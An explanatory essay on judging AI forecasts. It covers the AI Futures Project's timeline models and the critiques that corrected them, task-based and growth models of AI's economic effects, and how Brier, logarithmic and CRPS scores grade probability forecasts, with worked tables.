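The longest requirement is a thousand times the shortest, but with exponential growth that is only ten doublings. The difference moves the projected date by about two and a half years at the fast rate and by more than five at the slow rate.

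### The AI Futures Model

Anyone who extends the straight line on METR's graph also assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing as it has. The AI Futures Project therefore built a model in which the horizon depends on effective compute, and effective compute depends on how many chips and researchers the leading company has. Companies cannot multiply their spending and staff indefinitely, so in the model both grow more slowly in later years, which delays the projected date. The model also includes AI that helps with AI research, which makes the date earlier.

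The model tracks two skills that such research needs: coding, which lets a company run experiments faster, and research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Coding alone can speed up research only so much, because experiments also need chips. Lifland recalled on AXRP that unlimited coding labour, with today's chips and taste, would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model. Doubling research taste, however, doubles the value of every experiment.

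Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, and it adds up over time to a stock of research, R. Ideas get harder to find, so each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires the stock to grow by β factors of ten. Each such gain also improves the AI's taste enough to raise effort by m factors of ten. The stock therefore grows at a rate proportional to R^(m/β). If m is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and each doubling of the stock takes less time than the one before, even if the company buys no more chips. If m is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

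Nobody knows whether successive doublings of the research speed-up would take longer or shorter if taste were the only thing improving. With Lifland's median values in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations that drew values at random from his ranges. The forecasters estimate m partly from surveys about how much better a company's top researchers are than its typical ones, and partly from how quickly AI has gone from the bottom to the top of the human range in other fields.

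The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires as an input. At first, this estimate relied on the time horizon. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue, and each forecaster now weights the three differently.

The forecasters give uplift the most weight. They enter today's uplift and its current growth rate, and use these to work out what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of capability, and then the level at which it can do all of them. The revenue anchor links the leading AI company's sales to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder.

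Revenue is the easiest of the three to measure and has the least to do with coding. In 2025 the group tried a cruder version. It started with revenue of about $20 billion a year, multiplied it by 4.1 each year, and reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group called this somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

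All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but this is a weak reason for more confidence. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, and every version uses the same projections of chips and staff. Kokotajlo nevertheless took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift values. They also concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

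### The uplift calculation by hand

The simplified model assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The model has only three inputs, so a reader can check it with a calculator.

Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The dates below count from August 2026.

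| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift required | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 6.57 | 23 | July 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The value of 1.2 is the top of the range that METR found when it measured how much AI sped up developers. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, since they might have to work without it. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and Anthropic's staff claimed about 4. A present uplift of 2 is a compromise between these sources, and a reader who trusts METR's number more would add almost a year to the date.

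There is less evidence for the doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which would mean it doubled every two months. The second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth had been slower. He argues that staff who exaggerate will not distort the trend unless they exaggerate more than they used to. But the first figure is the median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from comparing different people and different averages.

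A reader of the blog raised a more basic objection. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, but the Automated Coder has to work without people. Suppose AI did 95% of the work instantly and engineers did the remaining 5% at their old speed. Uplift would be exactly 20, but the company would still need its engineers if that 5% was indispensable. The full model is meant to address this by estimating when AI will also be able to do the last coding tasks, which gives a median uplift of 32 when the Automated Coder arrives. But the model assumes how progress on those last tasks will go, and data from the period when AI handles the easier tasks provide little evidence about it.

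### What was wrong with the April 2025 model

The group's earlier model drew much harsher criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's documentation and code. Titotal objected more to the model's structure than to its numbers, and also found places where the documentation misdescribed what the code did.

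The forecasters had divided most of their probability about equally between two curves. In the exponential one, the time horizon doubled at a constant rate. In the "superexponential" one, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. These times form a geometric series, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. After t months the horizon is

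T(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This comes to about 38 hours after two years, and after three years it is about five working years. It becomes infinite at 45 months, and after that the formula gives complex numbers.

The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When one reader changed the horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the limit would be 90 months. Yet the 10% had no range of uncertainty in the original model. Lifland later said on AXRP that the choice "seems roughly reasonable or something".

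Lifland's main argument for a curve of this kind is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. He also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few extra skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks takes many. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can often complete a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes real experience. titotal adds that AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

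Another critic, a physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, rejected the idea of an infinite time horizon. The physicist argued that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and a plain exponential can reach ten years. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings have not become infinite. The forecasters replied that this view was reasonable and that users could enter it in the newer model by changing one setting. In December 2025, that change delayed Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

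Both curves fit the existing data tolerably well because they diverge only later. Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions would be just as justified in putting the point of infinity in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to withdraw an argument for the faster curve after titotal showed that it counted against that curve. He had reasoned that companies now release models sooner after training them, but shorter delays make progress between public releases look faster than it was inside the companies. By December 2025 the group had rebuilt its forecasting model and published the size of each correction. With Lifland's median values, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

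| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | about 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

The two-year correction came partly from a conceptual mistake. The old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, but the researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner. A bug in the code added to the error by overstating how much AI systems would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Nine days after publishing a post that explained these corrections, the group replaced two of the post's graphs, which had shown the new model's dates slightly too early and the progress after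 them slightly too fast.

Other reviewers accepted much of titotal's case but drew different conclusions. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the critique, and its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. That complaint is fair, since the forecast is about something that has never happened, but it doesn't excuse leaving the most influential number without a range. In defending modelling, Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the newer model much but trusts no other single method more. Publishing a model at least lets other people find its mistakes, and correcting the ones they found here moved the forecast by five years.

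### Checks to run on any such model

A reader can start by dividing the model's remaining distance to advanced AI by its rate of progress, by hand. For biological anchors, this gives a date within about a decade of the published median. If the result is much further off, it helps to find out which part of the model causes the difference, because the forecast depends on that part.

A reader can then do a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time across the range that informed people would defend and noting how far the date moves. In the simplified uplift model, lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.2 adds about 12 months. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 removes about 6, and raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than 4. It is therefore more useful to examine METR's study of developers than the definition of an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project shows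 the five most influential inputs on its model's home page and gives sensitivity results on a separate page. A published forecast should also include ranges for the inputs that move the date most. Hobbhahn complained that Cotra had not done this, and titotal made the same complaint about the 10%.

Entering an absurd value is a quick way to test a model's structure. If the most likely date stays the same when the starting horizon drops to 15 nanoseconds, the date comes from the assumed curve rather than the data.

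It helps to check how much of a projection lies beyond the last reliable measurement. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the time horizon trend since 2019 would continue for roughly another seven years, and the faster trend since 2024 for another two or three. Another useful check is to start the model a few years in the past and compare its output with what happened, although a good match proves little if the modeller chose the inputs to fit those same years.

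Finally, it helps to record the model's date and the forecaster's own date separately, because a headline may use a number from the model that the forecaster has already rejected. In December 2025 Lifland's model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he set his own median at the middle of 2032 to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of reaching it by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60% in his own forecast.

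## Models of how fast AI spreads through work and the economy

A model that correctly dates the Automated Coder may still be little help in predicting when hospitals, insurers and tax offices will work differently. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for full automation of labour fell 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. A year earlier the gap had been 104 years. The 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions more than it reflects adoption. Sarma and colleagues take the full-automation date to include economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to leave adoption aside and think about whether machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

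### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known argument for a slow transition, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative economic effects "on the timescale of decades". They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society through the same chain of steps as earlier normal technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and that people can intervene at each step. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

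| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Finding new research approaches |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Turning a capable model into something useful |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, rules and laws |

A company can put a new model into its chatbot almost at once. The later stages depend on people who have other work to do, and often on many of them agreeing to change at the same time.

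Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, gives the example of a model from the software company Epic that performed poorly at predicting sepsis in hospitals. A high average score can hide such failures. If a system handles 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 95% of them right, somebody has to find the 50 errors, which may mean checking every claim if the errors follow no pattern. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

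Organisations and laws can delay the adoption of a technology long after it works. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. They also find that earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI can speed up, and the work that remains slow is often slow for legal reasons. In some fields competition cancels the gain. For example, a court case doesn't end any sooner if the lawyers on both sides can write twice as many motions.

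The guide also distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. It gives little weight to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because curious early users will try anything that gets enough publicity, and a year later the total had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

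That last figure also shows how quickly a delay can end. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably see this as evidence that companies have to work on products as well as models. But one product change removed an obstacle that had lasted most of a year, and nobody had to learn anything. Laws and hospital procedures will probably be harder to change.

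The two authors don't expect better models to remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI systems. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 began to agree with them, since their argument had never depended on AI progress slowing down. They added that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the argument either.

### What could prove it false

If neither a weak model nor a strong one is evidence for or against the thesis, the thesis has to be tested in other ways. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions about AI's abilities that could serve as tests. They think AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

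If AI systems already match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, as Astral Codex Ten reports, they need only a clear lead to falsify the forecasting prediction. But the guide also predicts that AI will improve human forecasters. A team that can consult the AI it is competing against is unlikely to lose by much, so a fair test has to specify in advance which tools the humans may use. The persuasion prediction is harder to grade. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds about a tax, or persuades them to donate, wouldn't settle it unless the researchers could show that the change went against those people's interests.

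The forecast is less specific about society as a whole. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, the answer was "pretty much like the world in 2025". That gives a date but no way to measure the similarity. A reader could supply one by writing down the 2025 values for growth, unemployment and hours worked with AI, and deciding how large a change in each would make the forecast wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They present their thesis as a causal account of how technology affects society, and say that many readers find it almost tautological.

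The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that gradual effects don't imply continuity with past technologies. That objection is sound, though limited. An exponential process also looks slow near its beginning, so a few years of modest effects fit both views.

The authors write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and they concede in a footnote in the guide that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Amodei was saying by September 2026 that AI had begun to do so, though not yet without human help. By the authors' own reasoning, a reader who believes him should be somewhat less confident in the thesis than in 2025.

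### An estimate built from tasks

Economists can put a number on slow diffusion. Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated as a working paper in 2024, treats the economy as a large collection of tasks and estimates how much cheaper AI will make them. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of the economy add up:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

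If restaurant meals make up 5% of the economy and a better oven cuts the cost of each meal by 10%, the economy can produce the same goods with about 0.5% fewer resources. Economists call this a gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used.

Acemoglu put the share of tasks at 4.6%. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, but firms would find it profitable to use AI on only about 23% of those within ten years. He put the cost saving at 14.4%, because experiments with people who wrote documents or answered customers suggested an average saving of about 27% in labour costs, and labour accounts for a little over half of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI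 to learn.

The table shows what happens with larger inputs.

| Tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.35% |

To move from the first row to the second, firms only have to find AI worth using on every task that Acemoglu already counted as exposed. AI itself doesn't have to improve. The 23% is therefore the input to examine first. It came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one job. An employee can give a language model a new job by typing an instruction, so 23% looks low for language models, although checking the results also costs money.

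The estimate leaves out some ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four channels Acemoglu distinguishes. The estimate covers two of them, in which AI takes over tasks or helps people do them. It omits the other two, in which AI makes already automated tasks cheaper to perform or creates new tasks. It also omits faster scientific research, which could matter more than any saving on paperwork.

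Hulten's theorem also works best for small changes. If AI did half of all tasks at almost no cost, spending would shift towards the other half, and the original spending shares would no longer describe the economy. The change in the table's last row is already large enough to make the formula less reliable.

### A model in which growth pays for more AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation designed for large changes, and anyone can run it online. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates how much people invest in AI, so users don't have to supply that figure.

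In the simulation, a planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as factories. More chips and better software increase effective compute. Larger training runs then let AI take over more tasks, which raises output and gives the planner more to invest the next year.

Output in the model is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

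where K is ordinary capital, F is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. T combines all labour tasks, whether people or AI systems do them. The exponents set how much each input matters.

The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. It stays at its starting value until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase until it reaches 100%. Suppose it takes five tenfold increases to get from the threshold to full automation. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, as it has since the biological anchors report, that would take slightly less than five years. Users can choose a wider gap between the threshold and full automation.

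Until then, the remaining tasks limit output. In GATE the tasks are complements, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A company with unlimited free accounting still needs someone to repair the roof. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. It assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, fixed capital and land, an exponent of 0.6 on T, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. These values are illustrative, not Epoch's defaults. The two columns correspond to GATE's two extreme options for displaced workers.

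| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output if displaced workers leave the labour force | Maximum output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.03x | 1.06x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 2.3x |
| 90% | 4x | 16x |
| 99% | 16x | 250x |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The first row uses Acemoglu's share of tasks. Even if AI did those tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, output would rise by only 3% to 6%. Most of the gap between his result and an economic explosion therefore comes from the share of tasks rather than his assumption about cost savings, and the last few per cent of tasks matter most. Once AI can do every task, people can add to the supply of labour by making chips, much as they now add to the supply of machines, and reinvestment can keep growth going.

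GATE assumes that full automation is possible, so its results can't show that AI will get there. Epoch chose this assumption deliberately because the model is meant for studying the transition to AGI. An optional setting makes the model's planner uncertain whether full automation is possible, which reduces investment, but the true automation curve still ends at 100%.

Several other assumptions make the standard version too fast. The planner foresees how AI will develop and invests as if society captured all the benefits of research, whereas a real company loses some of them to its competitors, though another setting corrects for this. Training data never runs short. GATE includes extra costs for expanding factories and computing capacity too quickly, but the equations above leave out the time a hospital takes to rewrite its procedures or a parliament takes to amend a law. AI starts a task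 once the training run is large enough and the planner assigns chips to the task, so Narayanan and Kapoor's final stage takes no time.

One omission may instead make GATE's results too conservative, as Epoch concedes. AI in the model improves chips and software but doesn't speed up research in the rest of the economy. Including that effect would often make growth accelerate without limit, and the model's planner can't sensibly choose between plans that all yield infinite consumption.

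### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in US GDP, compared with about 2.0% in the usual medium-run forecasts and 1.7% in long-run ones. All five groups in the study, including employees of AI companies, gave the same median forecast.

The economists made this forecast while expecting AI to keep improving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and runs semi-autonomous laboratories. They gave 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The remaining 39% went to slower progress.

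The researchers also asked what would happen if the rapid scenario came true. The table combines the median economist's answers, as Wladawsky-Berger and the institute report them.

| Measure, United States | 2025 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.1% | 55% |
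| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

These are large changes by ordinary standards. Annual productivity growth would rise by one percentage point by 2030, about 15 times Acemoglu's annual figure. The economists attribute roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050, or ten million jobs, to AI. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI experts forecast even faster growth, at 3.7% in 2030 and 5.3% in 2050.

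For a world with such capable machines, though, 3.5% is remarkably low. After 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5% would be about 55% larger than one growing at 1.7%. In the simplified version of GATE above, AI produces roughly the same gain by automating half of all tasks while the displaced workers do no other work. Either the economists expect people to keep doing much of the work that AI could do, or they expect something else to hold growth back.

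In explaining their forecasts, many of the economists cited the decades between earlier inventions and their effects on productivity. Others mentioned slow construction of power plants and data centres, ageing populations and trade wars. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. None of these reasons rules out a much larger effect, and the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress was wide, from 1% to 7%.

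The working paper also attributes most of the disagreement among experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different views of how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore expect the same benchmark results until 2030 and still forecast very different economic growth.

The unconditional forecast is precisely worded but will be hard to grade. American growth often changes by more than half a percentage point from one year to the next, so growth of 2.5% in 2030 wouldn't show that AI had added anything. An average over several years would be a better test, and productivity figures for the industries that use AI most would be better still.

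### What the use of AI shows so far

We can't yet tell from national growth figures which of these models is more accurate. Todd found no large effect of AI on GDP or employment by September 2026, which is what Acemoglu's estimate implies. But GATE also produces little extra output while AI can do only a small share of tasks. Data on how people use AI are more informative than growth figures.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes figures that Narayanan and Kapoor had used to show that adoption was shallow. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The 40% figure doesn't measure how much people use AI, and surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI, such as the US Census Bureau's, have the same weakness. They count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its claims department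 around AI, so the share of firms using AI can rise quickly while the work hardly changes.

Judging by the same figures, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected looks more likely to be too low than too high. If we treat hours of use as a measure of tasks affected, the top of the range had already reached three quarters of the 4.6% he estimated for a whole decade. Multiplying the top of the range by his 14.4% saving gives a productivity gain of 0.5%. That figure is generous, because an hour with a chatbot may save no time, and a worker who finishes early may not produce more. The bottom of the range gives only 0.07%.

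Medicine fits the slow view better. The guide cites a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors said they used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Models improved a great deal over that year, so their limited ability probably doesn't fully explain the small increase.

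AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than that. But the AI Futures Project's 2025 projection started from revenue of $20 billion a year, less than a thousandth of American GDP, which helps explain why national statistics can look unremarkable despite such rapid growth. Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, which can overstate the benefit because some customers are firms running trials that they will later abandon. The profits of firms that use AI come closer to measuring the benefit, but they can understate it. If every insurer cuts its costs with AI and competition forces them all to lower their premiums, productivity rises while profits stay the same.

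Programming should show effects early, because programmers adopted AI quickly and few laws restrict how they use it. But Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code overstates the gain in productivity, and Greenblatt expects that making engineers much faster would speed up AI progress by far less. This is the bottleneck from GATE on the scale of one company. Counting finished programs and their users would test the economic models better than counting lines of code. If AI takes over testing, design and sales as well, releases of useful software should start to catch up with the volume of code. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the bottlenecks lie, releases should continue to lag even as AI improves.

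There is one sign of a faster effect in the labour market. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but it found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI caused the gap, it did so within four years of the release of ChatGPT, in a process that is supposed to take decades. But an employer can leave a junior post empty without reorganising anything, so this effect could come long before the deeper changes that growth depends on.

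## Scoring a probability forecast

A yes-or-no prediction turns out right or wrong when its deadline passes. A probability needs a score instead, because an event that someone gave a 30% chance can happen without showing that the 30% was a mistake. A good scoring rule gives better scores to probabilities closer to the outcome. It also gives forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believe, a requirement that some obvious formulas fail.

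### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

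The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As a penalty, it is

log penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Certainty in the right answer costs nothing and a 50% guess costs 0.69. Certainty in the wrong answer costs an infinite amount.

The scores use squaring or a logarithm because the plain gap between probability and outcome would reward forecasters for stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, and works out the average score to expect from stating various numbers.

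| Stated probability | Expected plain gap | Expected Brier score | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Under the plain gap, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point using a die. If forecasters earn the probability they gave to the right answer, someone forecasting whether a die will land on six does better on average by stating 5% than the true 17%. The Brier and log columns are both lowest at 70%, the honest answer.

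This holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The expected log penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, is also zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if its expected penalty is lowest only when p equals q. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, and he published his answer in 1950.

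Published scores follow different conventions. The competition in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Metaculus reverses the sign of the log score, so higher is better.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists in the field 8.6%. The event happened, so y is 1. The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and their log penalty is −ln 0.023, or 3.77.

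| | Probability | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| A 50% guess | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did far worse than a coin toss, and the experts scored better under both rules. But the superforecasters' Brier score is only 14% worse than the experts', while their log penalty is 54% worse. The Brier score depends on a forecast's distance from 100%, and both forecasts were far from it. The difference in log penalty depends on the ratio between the forecasts, and the experts thought the event 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Forecasts of 25% and 93.5% have the same ratio, so their log penalties would also differ by 1.32 points, but their Brier scores would differ by 0.56, almost five times the gap between the two groups.

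If AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have scored better by only 0.007 Brier points. Forecasting 2.3% instead of 8.6% therefore risked losing 0.119 points to gain 0.007, which improves the average score only if the true chance of gold is below about 5.5%.

One miss like this can dominate the average score in a short record. Suppose a forecaster has averaged a Brier score of 0.10 and a log penalty of 0.33 on 19 other questions. The table adds a twentieth, on which an event the forecaster thought unlikely happens.

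| Probability given to the event | Average Brier score | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 0.137 | 0.44 |
| 2.3% | 0.143 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.145 | 0.66 |
| 0% | 0.145 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, giving 2.3% to an event that then happens is penalized nearly as heavily as giving it 0%. Under the log score, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% ends up with an average close to that of someone who answered 50% to every question, and one who gave it 0% receives an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset. If the forecaster who gave 2.3% had answered 199 other questions instead of 19, the miss would have raised their average Brier score only from 0.100 to 0.104.

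Honest forecasters do best under either rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, and all real forecasters are imperfect. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster gives it 0% while another gives it 25%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125. The log score puts the second far ahead, because the first has ruled out something that happens one time in ten. Jewson argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that the score can pick the wrong forecast and that meteorologists should replace it. The log score seems the better choice for questions about AI catastrophes or sudden breakthroughs, where the serious mistake is to treat an unlikely event as impossible.

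The log score is also more sensitive to mistakes in how questions are resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that if some questions resolve wrongly, a forecaster can improve their log score by avoiding probabilities near 0% and 100%, even when the true probability is that extreme. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits how much any one question can hurt a forecaster's score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration, which a reader can easily do in a spreadsheet.

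### Dates and quantities

Many AI forecasts are distributions over dates, and the simplest way to check one is to find where the outcome fell in it. If the superforecasters' 2.3% was the chance of gold by the end of 2025, the event came within the earliest 2.3% of their distribution. Over many questions, about a quarter of outcomes should fall before a forecaster's 25% date, half before the median and a quarter after the 75% date. If nearly half arrive before the 25% date, the forecaster expects events too late.

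That check doesn't reward precision, since someone can pass it with very wide distributions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. It treats a date forecast as a long series of yes-or-no questions ("Will it have happened by the end of 2027? By the end of 2028?"), works out the Brier score for each, and adds them up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the event will have happened by date x. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 before y, the date the event actually happened, and 1 from then on. If x is in years, the score is also in years. A lower score is better.

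An invented forecast gives 10% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 40% to 2029, 20% to 2030 and 10% to 2031. The chances of arrival by the end of each year are therefore 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%. If the event happens in 2028, the correct answer is no for 2027 and yes for the other four years. The five Brier scores are 0.01, 0.49, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.60 years. The table compares this forecast with two others.

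| Forecast | Score if it happens in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 2029 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Concentrated on 2029 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
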